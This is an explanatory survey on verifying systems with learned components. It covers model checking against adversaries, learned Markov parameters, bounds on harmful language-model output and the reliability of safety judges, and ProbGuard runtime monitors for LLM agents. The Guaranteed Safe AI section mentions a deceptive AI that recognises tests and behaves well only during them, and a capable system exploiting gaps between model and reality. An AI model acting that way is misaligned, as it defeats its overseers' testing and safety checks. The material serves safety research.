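Yan and colleagues also report 82 feet for their two-second game. They find that cooperating pilots can reach a safe separation sooner than in a zero-sum analysis. The zero-sum result is thus too pessimistic for ordinary air traffic, where both pilots want to avoid a collision, but it is the relevant one for a hostile intruder.

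### Why an error rate doesn't cover an attacker

Suppose flight records show that intruders cancel the other pilot's manoeuvre in 1% of seconds. An engineer could put this rate into the model:

```
[] turn=1 -> 0.99:(apart'=true) + 0.01:(apart'=false);
```

The gap stays below 100 feet after three seconds if the intruder cancels the manoeuvre in the first or second second. (Doing so only in the third still leaves 104 feet.) The probability of this is 1 − 0.99² = 0.02. An attacker would cancel the manoeuvre every time, and the gap would then always be 80 feet. To cover this case, the model needs a choice instead of a probability:

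```
[apart]  turn=1 -> (apart'=true);
[cancel] turn=1 -> (apart'=false);
```

The maximum probability of a gap below 100 feet is now 1. A confidence interval around the 1% would not have helped, because it accounts for the limited number of records but is valid only if future intruders behave like the recorded ones.

A network's measured error rate has the same weakness. If a network misreads 1% of positions, someone who moves at random will trigger few mistakes, but an attacker who knows those positions can seek them out.

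*Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Neural Perception Mechanisms* (Yan, Santos and colleagues, 2023) shows this with a game between a pursuer and an evader. The pursuer uses a neural network to estimate which of nine cells it is in. The paper compares strategies computed for two versions of the network, one less accurate than the other. The less accurate network repeatedly misidentified the cell, so the pursuer took wrong actions. The evader's strategy exploited these mistakes, and the pursuer did considerably worse.

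The two 2022 studies let every player's decisions depend on the full state of the game, as in the ordinary MDP that DeepDECS had to avoid. The 2023 model corrects this by giving the pursuer only the network's outputs and a set of probabilities for where the evader might be. The evader still knows the full state, including the outputs of the pursuer's network, which is a cautious assumption about an attacker.

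The same method can design a car's response to a pedestrian. A network trained on traffic videos takes two successive positions of the pedestrian and classifies the pedestrian as unlikely, likely or very likely to cross. The model treats the pedestrian as a fully informed opponent, so a safe strategy is safe against anything the pedestrian can do under the model's rules. The researchers found a safe strategy for the car in many cases. In one case the network detected the intention to cross much later, and they couldn't find a strategy that was always safe.

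Even a fully informed opponent can use only the actions listed in the model. The pedestrian can cross or turn back, but can't wear clothing that confuses the car's camera, because the network in the model receives correct positions. Including that attack would require modelling how clothing changes the image and how the image affects the reported position. The calculations are already slow with four coordinates as input, because operations on polyhedra take a lot of computation.

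## Markov models whose probabilities are learned

For some systems, the states are easy to list but the probabilities are hard to specify. A heart patient may be at home, in hospital or dead, but the probability of moving from one state to another depends on age, sex and medical history. A predictor fitted to patient records can supply these probabilities, which gives every patient a different Markov chain. An ordinary model checker can analyse these chains one at a time. *Formal Verification of Markov Processes with Learned Parameters* (Maaz and Chan, 2025) shows how to compute the best and worst case over a whole group, such as all patients over 65.

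### One formula for many chains

Suppose a device succeeds with probability 0.80 on each attempt and otherwise gets stuck. A stuck device may crash, recover and try again, or stay stuck. The chances depend on the supply voltage x, which runs from 0 (the lowest permitted) to 1 (the highest). A linear model fitted to the device's logs predicts a crash with probability 0.02 + 0.04x per step and a recovery with probability 0.10 + 0.10x:

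```
dtmc
const double x;

module device
  s : [0..3] init 0;
  [] s=0 -> 0.80:(s'=2) + 0.20:(s'=1);
  [] s=1 -> (0.02+0.04*x):(s'=3) + (0.10+0.10*x):(s'=0)
          + (0.88-0.14*x):(s'=1);
  [] s>1 -> true;
endmodule
```

There are two undecided states, 0 for trying and 1 for stuck. Let u and w be the probabilities of ever crashing from each of them, and let c and r be the predicted crash and recovery probabilities. Then

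u = 0.20w
w = c + ru + (1 − c − r)w

Parametric model checking solves such equations with x left as a symbol. Here it gives u = (1 + 2x)/(25 + 30x), which rises from 0.040 at the lowest voltage to 0.055 at the highest. The device therefore meets a limit of 0.06 at every permitted voltage.

A model with a separate range for each probability would give a worst case of 0.086, and the device would fail the check. This worst case combines the highest crash probability, at x = 1, with the lowest recovery probability, at x = 0, although no single voltage produces both.

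### From predictors to a bilinear program

A single formula is impractical when the predictor is a large decision tree or a neural network. Maaz and Chan therefore pass the unsolved equations to an optimiser, which searches for the largest u that satisfies them along with c = 0.02 + 0.04x, r = 0.10 + 0.10x and 0 ≤ x ≤ 1. The terms cw, ru and rw each multiply two unknowns, so this is a bilinear program. If the predictor's outputs were fixed, the equations would be linear.

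A different predictor changes only the lines for c and r. Take a tree that predicts c = 0.03 for voltages up to 0.6 and c = 0.05 above that. With an extra variable b that must be 0 or 1, the tree becomes

c = 0.03 + 0.02b, 0.6b ≤ x ≤ 0.6 + 0.4b

A larger tree needs more such variables. A ReLU network needs one per hidden neuron, with the same four inequalities that Bacci and Parker use. Neural classifiers also apply a softmax at the end, and logistic regression applies a similar function. Linear constraints can't express either function, so the solver approximates them with short linear pieces.

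General solvers split the ranges of the unknowns into smaller and smaller parts and discard those that can't contain the best solution. This goes much faster if the ranges are narrow from the start. Maaz and Chan compute the highest and lowest output of each predictor, convert these into ranges for the transition probabilities, and derive ranges for u and w. They then narrow these with the interval Gauss–Seidel method, which repeatedly solves each equation for one unknown, using the current ranges of the others. For the device, the ranges for u are:

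| What may vary | Lowest u | Highest u |
|---|---|---|
| Every coefficient separately (Gauss–Seidel) | 0.017 | 0.150 |
| c and r separately, with probabilities summing to 1 | 0.022 | 0.086 |
| Only the voltage (bilinear program) | 0.040 | 0.055 |

The Gauss–Seidel range is wide, but it only limits where the final search has to look. (In the January 2025 version of their paper, Maaz and Chan print a two-state example with a reward of 0 to 100 in each state and a lower bound of 39.36 on the total. If both rewards are 0, the total is also 0, so the bound can't be right. The printed results fit a range of 50 to 200 for the second reward, so the mistake is probably in the text and not in the method.)

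### The speed-up and the case study

Maaz and Chan compared their method with solving the full problem directly in Gurobi, a leading commercial solver. In one experiment, decision trees supplied the rewards, the starting distribution and one row of the transition table of a 20-state chain. Their method cut the average time from 82.1 to 0.7 seconds with trees of depth 6 (a 117-fold speed-up), and from 665.3 to 1.7 seconds with trees of depth 8 (391-fold).

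Nearly all of this speedup came from adding bounds on the total reward. If each reward lies between two limits, the total lies between those limits multiplied by a constant. Adding these bounds made the solver 153 times as fast, and the Gauss–Seidel step brought no further gain. According to the January version, Maaz and Chan switched off Gurobi's presolve, which simplifies a problem and tightens its bounds before the search, so the speedup may be smaller with presolve on.

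Neural networks remain difficult. Gurobi alone reached the 20-minute time limit on every instance, even with a single hidden layer of 5 neurons. The new method solved all instances with one hidden layer and most with two, but often timed out with two layers of 20 neurons.

The case study uses a 20-state Markov chain to model people who have a cardiac arrest outside hospital. The states record how disabled patients are at discharge, in the first year and in later years, and whether they have died. Maaz and Chan trained a decision tree on data from 22,017 cardiac arrests in Canada. The tree uses age, sex, details of the arrest and the time to defibrillation to predict a patient's condition at discharge, on a scale from perfect health to death. They then computed the highest net monetary benefit, a measure that combines health gains and costs, for each sex and found that it was about 50% higher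 for men than for women.

Maaz and Chan attribute this to lower mortality among men and cite other research that found such a difference. But a maximum describes only the most favourable combination of circumstances in each group, so it is weak evidence about typical patients. The study also doesn't need the bilinear method, because the tree supplies only the starting distribution. The transition probabilities and rewards come from the literature, so each state has a fixed value, and checking each leaf of the tree would find the maximum.

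The results are exact for the predictor, even if the predictor is inaccurate. In the paper's sample code, a classifier learns from randomly labelled inputs between 0 and 1, and the optimiser then looks for the highest total reward with one input at least 65 and the other at least 100. The code only demonstrates the software, but a user with real data could also optimise over inputs far outside the training range, and the method has no step that would detect this.

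### Probabilities from counts

Bayesian estimation combines counts with what an engineer believed beforehand, and also gives a measure of the remaining uncertainty. Gerasimou and Zhao (2026), in *Leveraging System-Level Observations to Inform Bayesian Learning of Model Parameters*, describe the usual version. The engineer states a best guess p₀ for a transition probability and a strength n₀, the number of observations that the guess is worth. If the system then makes the transition k times in n opportunities, the new estimate is

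(n₀p₀ + k)/(n₀ + n)

Suppose the engineer's guess is a crash probability of 0.02. The estimate after 200 attempts depends on how strongly the engineer believed it:

| Strength of the guess | Estimate after 10 crashes | Estimate after no crashes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.0001 |
| 100 | 0.040 | 0.007 |
| 1,000 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

The estimate never reaches 0, so a transition that testers haven't observed stays possible in the model. TaxiNet, for example, never classified a left heading as right in 2,101 images. If all sets of probabilities were considered equally likely before testing, the estimated probability of this error would be 1/2,104, or about 0.0005.

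The full result is a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each value of the probability is. With a strength of 100 and 10 crashes, 95% of the distribution lies between roughly 0.02 and 0.065. Unlike a Clopper–Pearson interval, this range depends on the engineer's guess. One can see how this uncertainty affects the whole system by drawing many values from the distribution and putting each into the formula from parametric model checking.

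The same update can run while the system operates, as in the early framework KAMI. A long record of past observations then makes the estimate slow to change. If a device has crashed in 2% of 10,000 attempts and the true rate jumps to 10%, the estimate after another 1,000 attempts is only about 2.7%. Later extensions of KAMI therefore give old observations less weight.

### Learning from whole missions

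Experts often can't estimate the probability of a single transition, but they may know how the whole system performs. Gerasimou and Zhao's method, EPIK, uses this knowledge at the design stage to infer the transition probabilities, which serve as starting estimates for later updates.

Their example is a fruit-picking robot that reaches the right position with probability 0.9. Let a be the probability that it then fails to pick the fruit, and b the probability that it tries again after a failure. Parametric model checking gives

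- success: 0.9(1 − a)/(1 − 0.9ab)
- time in seconds: (2.8 + 2.7a)/(1 − 0.9ab)
- energy: (1.9 + 0.9a)/(1 − 0.9ab)

Experts report from 200 earlier missions that the robot succeeds with probability 0.8 and takes 4.75 seconds on average. Nobody has measured its energy use. Solving the first two equations gives a = 0.316 and b = 0.811, and substituting these values into the third gives a predicted energy use of 2.84 units.

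Both reports are necessary because the success probability alone doesn't show how often the robot fails or retries. The probability would also be 0.8 if the robot failed 11% of picks and never retried, which takes 2.0 units, or if it failed 56% and always retried, which takes 4.8 units.

EPIK represents a and b as Beta distributions instead of single numbers, and uses a genetic algorithm to search for the distributions that most closely reproduce the reported success and time. If the experts' reports contradict each other, no distributions fit them all, and the remaining mismatch serves as a warning. In a controlled test with one unknown probability, the average results came within 0.004 of the correct values. Gerasimou and Zhao had calculated those values from the same model, so the test shows that EPIK can invert the formulas but doesn't show whether they describe a real robot.

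They stress that the results hold only if the experts' reports and the structure of the model are correct. The structure could easily be wrong here. A fruit that the robot has failed to pick once is probably harder to pick than average, but the model uses the same a for every attempt.

### Several models at once

Many systems need more than one model, for instance because one part depends on timing and another on decisions. Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025), in *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models*, present ULTIMATE, a framework that checks such models together. Their main example is a robot that helps a person with restricted mobility put on a coat. It has four models:

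- A continuous-time Markov chain describes how the robot takes the coat from a peg, which it should do within 90 seconds.
- A Markov chain describes a monitor that judges whether the user is all right, using a fast neural network, a slower but more accurate one, or both.
- Another Markov chain describes the component that decides how often the monitor uses each network.
- A partially observable MDP describes the dressing itself. The robot can dress the user slowly or quickly, but it knows only the monitor's reading and not the user's true state.

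ULTIMATE determines which models depend on results from others, estimates the remaining parameters from data, and checks each model after the ones it depends on. Suppose three attempts to take the coat lasted 47, 92 and 61 seconds. The average is 66.7 seconds, and if every attempt succeeds, the chain gives a probability of 1 − e^(−90/66.7) = 0.74 of finishing within the 90-second limit. The dressing model then uses this as a fixed probability.

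The monitor and the component that configures it depend on each other, so neither can be analysed first. Suppose, in an invented example, that the fast network is right 80% of the time and the slow one 95%, and that the component chooses the fast one with a probability equal to the monitor's overall accuracy A. Then A = 0.80A + 0.95(1 − A), which gives A = 0.826. For ordinary Markov chains, ULTIMATE obtains such equations through parametric model checking and solves them numerically. For other models, it searches for values that make the inputs and outputs match as closely as possible.

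Calinescu and colleagues prove that the procedure returns the correct value. Their proof assumes that the solver finds the relevant solution, but such equations can have several solutions, and a numerical search can stop at the wrong point.

Property checks in five case studies, including a fleet of mobile robots and a motion sensor linked to smart lighting, took 0.03 to 3.1 seconds each, which shows that combining the models takes little time. The studies are less informative about learning from data, because the listed inputs are predefined numbers in all but the dressing example.

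The models also exchange single numbers, which omit the uncertainty in each estimate and any shared cause of failure. Suppose picking and monitoring each fail with probability 0.1 in good light and 0.5 in poor light, and half of all sessions are in poor light. If the failures are independent in each kind of light, both fail in 13% of sessions, but multiplying the average failure probabilities of 0.3 from two separate models gives 9%.

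### Who vouches for the model?

Every method so far proves something about a model, and someone has to vouch for the model's accuracy. The same problem arises on a much larger scale in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), where Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue that developers of sufficiently powerful or safety-critical AI systems should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee. The guarantee would rest on a world model (a mathematical description of how the system affects its surroundings), a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a proof or a bound on the probability of harm. PCTL is one of the languages they suggest for the specification.

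Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety each would provide. A learned simulator that nobody can inspect ranks near the bottom. Models that human experts have fully checked, even if machine learning helped write them, rank higher, and models proved to follow from the laws of physics rank above those. The researchers accept that people may be unable to write an accurate enough model by hand when a system deals with human users or the world economy, in which case machine learning would have to supply it.

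They argue against relying on tests because conditions change after testing, and because a deceptive system might recognise a test and behave well only during it. They compare AI with bridge building, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The main objection is that the proof covers only the model. TaxiNet's failures in dim light are an example of the gap between model and reality, which is likely to be larger in open-ended settings. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves point out that whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world. A capable system that searches for ways to reach its goal may also find actions that are safe in the model but dangerous in reality.

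Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a version of this objection, that the world may be too complex to model accurately enough. One of their answers is to include the uncertainty in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, this is 0.90 over 100 steps but only 0.37 over 1,000. For a situation that has never occurred, there are also no past cases from which to estimate ε. For human behaviour, they suggest allowing a whole set of possible behaviours and proving safety for each, much as a model checker treats an opponent's choices. This needs no probabilities, but if the set is large enough to be realistic, there may be no useful system that is safe against every behaviour in it.

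They also argue that an AI able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that accurate world models are possible. But people might not be able to check such a model, and a safety proof has to cover everything the system might do, while a dangerous plan requires an accurate prediction of only one course of events.

The best argument for world models is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. For example, the DeepDECS robot model mistakenly counted harmless waits as collisions, and anyone could find the error in the printed code. But writing a model down exposes only the assumptions it contains. A reader of the TaxiNet model can see that it treats errors in position and heading as independent, but the model includes nothing about the aircraft's shadow.

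Dalrymple has tried to put these ideas into practice as director of Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that frontier AI can deliver economic value in business- and safety-critical fields (Ammann, *Safeguarded AI*). In June 2025, the programme invited bids for £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning (DevelopmentAid, *Safeguarded AI Programme*, 2025). ARIA stopped the selection shortly before the deadline (ARIA, 2025). Dalrymple thought it more likely than not that no team would be chosen, and expected general progress in AI to provide many of the required abilities anyway.

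Nora Ammann has since taken over the programme, and ARIA describes a shift towards applications, probably starting with cybersecurity and microelectronics. As of late 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects with £22 million to test whether AI can help produce proofs for software and hardware in real use. Models are easiest to vouch for in these fields because engineers wrote the program or chip design and can read it line by line. Success there would advance computer security but provide little evidence that anyone can vouch for a learned model of patients, drivers or markets.

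## Text generated by a language model

In the Frozen Lake example, a language model chose moves in an environment that someone else had modelled. Model checking can also compute how likely a language model's own text is to contain something unwanted, such as an insult or a passage from a copyrighted book. Here nobody has to estimate or justify the transition probabilities, because the network already computes them to generate text.

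### The whole text as the state

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and the model has a fixed vocabulary of, say, 50,000 tokens. At each step, the model's network takes the text so far as input and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model then draws the next token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the step.

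Text generation is a Markov chain if the state is the whole text so far, including the prompt. The probability of moving from one text to the next is the probability the network assigns to the added token, which depends only on the text so far. The probability of a complete reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) proves that the chain is also finite. A model can read at most K tokens at once, and when the text gets longer, the oldest token drops out. The state therefore needs to include only the last K tokens, and a vocabulary of T tokens gives T + T² + … + T^K states. Zekri and colleagues trained a tiny model with two tokens and K = 3, which has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, and printed its complete transition table. For GPT-3, a model from 2020, the table would have about 10^9632 nonzero entries.

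The number of possible texts makes model checking difficult. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible texts after ten steps. Keeping only the three most likely tokens at each step reduces this to 3¹⁰ = 59,049 texts, which a model checker can easily handle.

### Keeping only the likeliest tokens

*Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) presents LLMChecker, a tool that builds a reduced chain of this kind and checks it with Storm. The user sets three limits, α, k and L. In each state, LLMChecker takes tokens from the most probable down until their total probability reaches α or it has k tokens, and it repeats this for L steps. All other tokens lead to an extra state that the chain never leaves.

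Suppose the prompt is "The player won because", and the network gives "he" a probability of 0.45, "the" 0.25, "of" 0.10 and "she" 0.04. With α = 0.8, LLMChecker keeps the first three. In PRISM's language, slightly simplified, the first step is:

```
[] id=0 -> 0.45:(id'=1)&(gender'=1)
         + 0.25:(id'=2)
         + 0.10:(id'=3)
         + 0.20:(id'=4);
```

The variable `id` gives each text its own number, and number 4 is the extra state. PCTL can't refer to the meaning of a text, so LLMChecker runs a scoring program on each text and stores the score as a whole number. The score `gender` is positive if the new text leans towards male terms and negative if towards female ones. The query `P=? [ F gender>0 ]` gives the probability that the model ever generates a text that leans male. Other programs score sentiment, readability and similarity to a protected text.

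In this example, the computed probability that the text leans female after one step is 0, although the network assigns "she" a probability of 0.04.

### What the cut discards

If each step keeps at least a share α of the probability, L steps keep at least α^L. Keeping 90% at each step guarantees only about 35% after ten steps (0.9¹⁰). Guaranteeing 90% requires an α of about 0.99 over ten steps and about 0.999 over 100 steps.

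The actual share may be higher, because a single token often has a probability well above α. It may also be lower, because the limit k can stop the selection before it reaches α, as happened in the tests. With α = 0.9, Gemma-2B produced a chain of 499 states over two steps when k was 9 and 9,637 states when k was 32,000. The larger k raised the computed probability of a male-leaning text from 0.004 to 0.005.

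Gross and colleagues tested six models, including Llama 2, Mistral and two versions of Gemma. The next table shows some of their results, along with α^L, the smallest share of the probability that the chain can contain if k never stops the selection early:

| Prompt | Event | Model | Result | α^L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player won because | Leans male within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B | 0.0365 | 0.33 |
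| | Leans female within 5 tokens | Mistral-7B | 0.0030 | 0.33 |
| Lolita, light of my life, | Very similar to the novel after 5 tokens | Gemma-7B | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| | | Gemma-2B | 0.06 | 0.59 |
| Our story | Stays readable for 10 tokens | Gemma-2B | 0.0158 | 0.006 |
| | | Llama 2 7B | 0.0000 | 0.006 |

LLMChecker leaves the kept probabilities unchanged instead of renormalising them, that is, scaling them up to add to 1. The kept texts therefore have their true probabilities, so the probability of reaching an event in the reduced chain is a lower bound on the true one. Renormalising would raise "he" from 0.45 to 0.56 in the example, and the computed probability of reaching an event could then be too high or too low.

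However, Gross and colleagues don't report how much probability went to the extra states, so their results don't give an upper bound on the true probability. A second query could compute the probability of ever entering an extra state, and adding that to the first result would give one.

A lower bound is enough to reveal a problem. Gemma-7B continues the opening of *Lolita* with something very close to the original at least a third of the time. But two lower bounds can't show which of two probabilities is larger. Gross and colleagues conclude that Mistral is biased towards male terms, and this may well be right, but up to two thirds of the probability could be missing from both figures. The zero for Llama 2 says even less, since the chain may have left out more than 99% of what the model could write. (They also describe Llama 2's continuations of "The exam was" as mostly negative, while their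 own table gives 0.01 for clearly positive text and 0.003 for clearly negative text.)

Even at five tokens, which is only a few words, the Mistral chain for male-leaning text had 255,085 states and took more than 13 hours to build and check.

### Bounds on both sides

*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) tracks the missing share of the probability and reports a lower and an upper bound. Its program, also called BEAVER, has no fixed limit per step, always extends the most likely unfinished text, and can stop at any time. If it drops unlikely tokens to save memory, it adds their probability to the upper bound.

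In a toy example from the BEAVER paper, a model has to write a command that lists the files in a directory without deleting files or changing permissions. After a few steps, BEAVER has found complete, acceptable commands with a total probability of 0.58. Texts that already contain a forbidden command have a total probability of 0.17, and the remaining 0.25 is undecided. The model therefore writes an acceptable command with a probability between 0.58 and 0.83.

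Such bounds can be used to compare models. On 300 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average probability of a non-toxic reply was between 0.68 and 0.91 for Qwen3-4B and between 0.03 and 0.32 for Gemma-3-12B. The ranges do not overlap, so Qwen3-4B did better whatever the undecided texts contain.

The gap closes faster when the text is more predictable. For email addresses of up to 16 tokens, the gap averaged at most 0.043 after 15 to 26 runs of the network per prompt. For computer code of up to 32 tokens, the average gap for Qwen3-4B was still 0.39 after about 220 runs, 0.25 after 1,160 and 0.15 after 6,130. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other order of exploration would resolve all texts above a given probability in fewer runs, so changing the order won't solve the problem of long replies.

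The gap is much smaller if the model samples mostly from likely tokens. Many systems sample only from the most likely tokens and renormalise their probabilities, so the renormalised chain is the correct model for these systems. They often also lower the temperature, which shifts probability towards tokens that are already likely. With one such configuration, the average gap for code fell from 0.25 to 0.01. That result holds only for that configuration, and anyone who has the model's weights can choose a different one.

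Models that write out their reasoning can produce thousands of tokens before the answer. Wadhwa and colleagues handle this by sampling the reasoning and computing bounds only for the short answer. Each bound is therefore valid only for the sampled reasoning, and a different sample can change it greatly. For one model, nine out of ten coding prompts were certified risky after some samples of reasoning and safe after others.

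Statistical model checking can handle replies of any length, but it easily misses rare events, which a tree can prove to be possible. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) use part of the tree to calculate a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply. Any part of the tree gives a valid bound, provided that a harmful text stays harmful whatever follows. In one test, sampling found no harmful reply and gave a range of 0 to 0.049 for the probability. A partial tree built with the same number of tokens gave a proven lower bound of 0.0000006. The two methods can be combined by taking the upper bound from sampling and the lower bound from a partial tree.

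All the tree methods need the network's probabilities at every step. A company can get these for its own models, and anyone can get them for models with public weights, but outsiders usually can't get them for a model they access over the internet.

### The probability of harmful text

A model that refuses a harmful request may still have been close to complying. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, measured this in October 2026 for 100 harmful requests from a public benchmark and four open models. When the models always wrote the likeliest token, all four refused every request. The researchers then built a tree of alternative replies to each request, using LLMChecker's selection rule, and added up the probabilities of the replies that a classifier labelled as harmful:

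| Model | Harmful replies, likeliest tokens only | Probability of harmful text in the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 |

Mistral has roughly a one-in-five chance of starting a harmful reply if it draws its tokens at random, but a test that checks one reply per request would rate it and the other models as equally safe.

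Generation only adds to the text, so the chain has no loops, and one pass from the ends of the tree back to the prompt gives the exact answer. The calculation therefore needs neither Storm nor a rule for when to stop value iteration.

Kapoor and colleagues assign the discarded probability to a state called "unknown" instead of renormalising. With their α of 0.99 and eight steps, the tree would contain at least 92% of the probability, but they also set k to 2, and they point out that the guarantee fails wherever the two most likely tokens don't reach 99%. If two tokens covered 80% at every step, the tree would contain only 17%. Kapoor and colleagues don't report the actual share, so the differences between the models may partly reflect how much of each model's output the tree contains.

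To compare the results with real samples, they drew 100 replies to each of 540 prompts based on 30 of the requests and had a different classifier label them. Prompts with a higher computed probability tended to produce harmful replies more often, with rank correlations between 0.53 and 0.73 for the four models (1 would be a perfect match). The computed probabilities are therefore useful for choosing which prompts to test further, but the correlations don't show that they are accurate.

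Eight tokens are also very little text to judge. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, found that classifiers reach about 85–95% of their usual quality after seeing 30% of a reply. This supports judging replies early, but 30% of a 300-token reply is 90 tokens. After eight tokens, a classifier can often detect whether the model has begun to refuse, but it has to predict what the rest of the reply would contain.

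### The label is learned too

Whether a text is harmful has no precise definition, unlike the number of replies, which a variable counted in the Bluetooth model. A second learned component therefore labels the text, and its errors directly affect the result.

Kapoor and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a general language model, as the labeller. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, compared the labels of this model and of a classifier trained for the task with those of human annotators on 596 texts. The published rates correspond to these counts:

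| Labeller | Harmful texts it found, out of 270 | Harmless texts it flagged, out of 326 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 |
| Dedicated classifier | 263 | 52 |

Suppose a model writes harmful text with probability 0.05, and these error rates apply. Storm's exact calculation would then give a probability of 0.05 × 47/270 + 0.95 × 3/326 = 0.017 with Qwen2.5-7B as the labeller, and 0.20 with the dedicated classifier.

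False alarms also invalidate the lower bound, because the sum then includes harmless texts. They matter most when harm is rare. The October study's results of 0.002 to 0.004 are lower than Qwen2.5-7B's false alarm rate in Gao's test (3/326 = 0.009), so mislabelled refusals could account for these results entirely.

The error rates from one study can't be applied unchanged to the other, though. A labeller that finds only 47 of 270 harmful texts would give a result of 0.17 even if every text were harmful, which is below the 0.211 found for Mistral. Gao didn't tune the labeller's instructions, and Kapoor and colleagues may have used better instructions or texts that were easier to label.

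Other studies confirm that the errors depend on the labeller and the subject. *SARSteer* (2025) reports a check of 500 replies in which a language model flagged 43 of 314 safe replies as unsafe and missed 3 of 186 unsafe ones. All 43 began with a refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) finds that language models recognise explicit harm such as violence better than bad advice in regulated fields such as finance. The two human annotators in the study by Mishra and colleagues gave the same label to 92.6% of 1,050 replies, but one marked 161 as harmful and the other 103.

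Wadhwa and colleagues state that their guarantees are relative to the chosen labeller. For toxicity, they used a classifier that scores each text, and counted texts scoring at least 0.5 as toxic. In an earlier experiment, raising this threshold from 0.4 to 0.8 reduced the number of risky prompts for one model from 243 to 201 out of 318.

An engineer can treat the labeller like TaxiNet and make a confusion matrix for it. If it flags a share r of harmful texts and a share f of harmless ones, a computed probability q corresponds to a true probability of

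(q − f)/(r − f)

For the dedicated classifier in the example, this turns 0.20 back into 0.05. But r and f are estimates, and when harm is rare, a small error in f can greatly change the result. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) combines a small set of human labels with a larger set of machine labels to give a statistical guarantee that accounts for the labeller's errors.

The human-labelled texts should be sampled from the model under test, with the same probabilities as in the tree. Texts in the same branch share their opening words, so a labeller that misjudges one will probably misjudge others in that branch. If the branch is likely, one systematic mistake can change the result more than thousands of errors on unlikely texts.

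## Language-model agents checked while they run

A language-model agent works on a task by calling tools, such as a web browser or a robot's controls, and reading what they return. A tree of possible texts can't cover such a run, because the run may take thousands of tokens and the network supplies no probabilities for what the tools return. Several research groups therefore model the agent's situation instead of the text, describing it with a few true-or-false statements. They use logs to count how often one situation follows another, and check the resulting Markov model while the agent works.

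*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *Pro2Guard* (2025), describes the system of this kind with the most test results.

### From a log to a probability

One of ProbGuard's examples is a household robot that must not stay out of the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A rule that checks for the violation itself would react only when the ten minutes are over, but ProbGuard is designed to warn earlier.

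An expert first chooses the statements that matter for safety: the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen, the time limit has passed. Each moment in a log then becomes a combination of three true-or-false values, called a symbolic state. This state leaves out everything else, including the conversation with the user.

ProbGuard next counts the transitions in recorded runs, or traces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30 traces all start with the stove on and the robot in the kitchen. The robot is in this state 34 times. It turns the stove off 26 times and leaves the kitchen 8 times. It comes back in time from 4 of these absences and stays away too long in the other 4. ProbGuard adds 1 to the count of every transition the expert considers possible, so that unobserved ones keep a small probability, much as in Bayesian estimation. The robot therefore leaves with probability 9/36 = 0.25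 and stays away too long with probability 5/10 = 0.5:

```
dtmc

module robot
  s : [0..3] init 1;
  [] s=1 -> 0.75:(s'=0) + 0.25:(s'=2);
  [] s=2 -> 0.5:(s'=1) + 0.5:(s'=3);
  [] s=0 | s=3 -> true;
endmodule
```

The stove is off in state 0. In state 1 the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen, in state 2 the robot is away, and in state 3 the robot has been away too long. PRISM computes the probability of never reaching state 3 as 0.86 from the kitchen and 0.43 from elsewhere.

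ProbGuard intervenes when this probability falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.7, it intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen. It can either stop the agent or add a warning to the prompt and let the agent choose its next action. The warning includes the rule, the current state and the computed risk.

The chain stays the same during operation, so PRISM can compute the probability for every state beforehand. For a model with 32 states, looking up the stored values reduces the delay per decision from about 430 milliseconds to less than 50. Because these values are fixed, each symbolic state either always triggers an intervention or never does. In the example, the whole calculation amounts to the rule "intervene whenever the robot leaves the kitchen with the stove on", and the chain provides a way to derive such rules from data.

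### Results in the household and on the road

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. They learned a chain from 30 traces for each task.

| Response | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
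| Stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Add a warning | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting reduces unsafe behaviour by 94%, but it also reduces completed tasks by 82%. Without a monitor the two rates add up to 100%, so each run apparently counts as either unsafe or completed. If so, the monitor stopped 94% of the runs that would have become unsafe and 82% of those that would have completed the task. Stopping 82% of runs at random would have reduced unsafe behaviour by 82%, so at this threshold the predictions are only a little better than chance. Adding a warning worked much better, reducing unsafe behaviour by 65% and completed tasks by only 20%.

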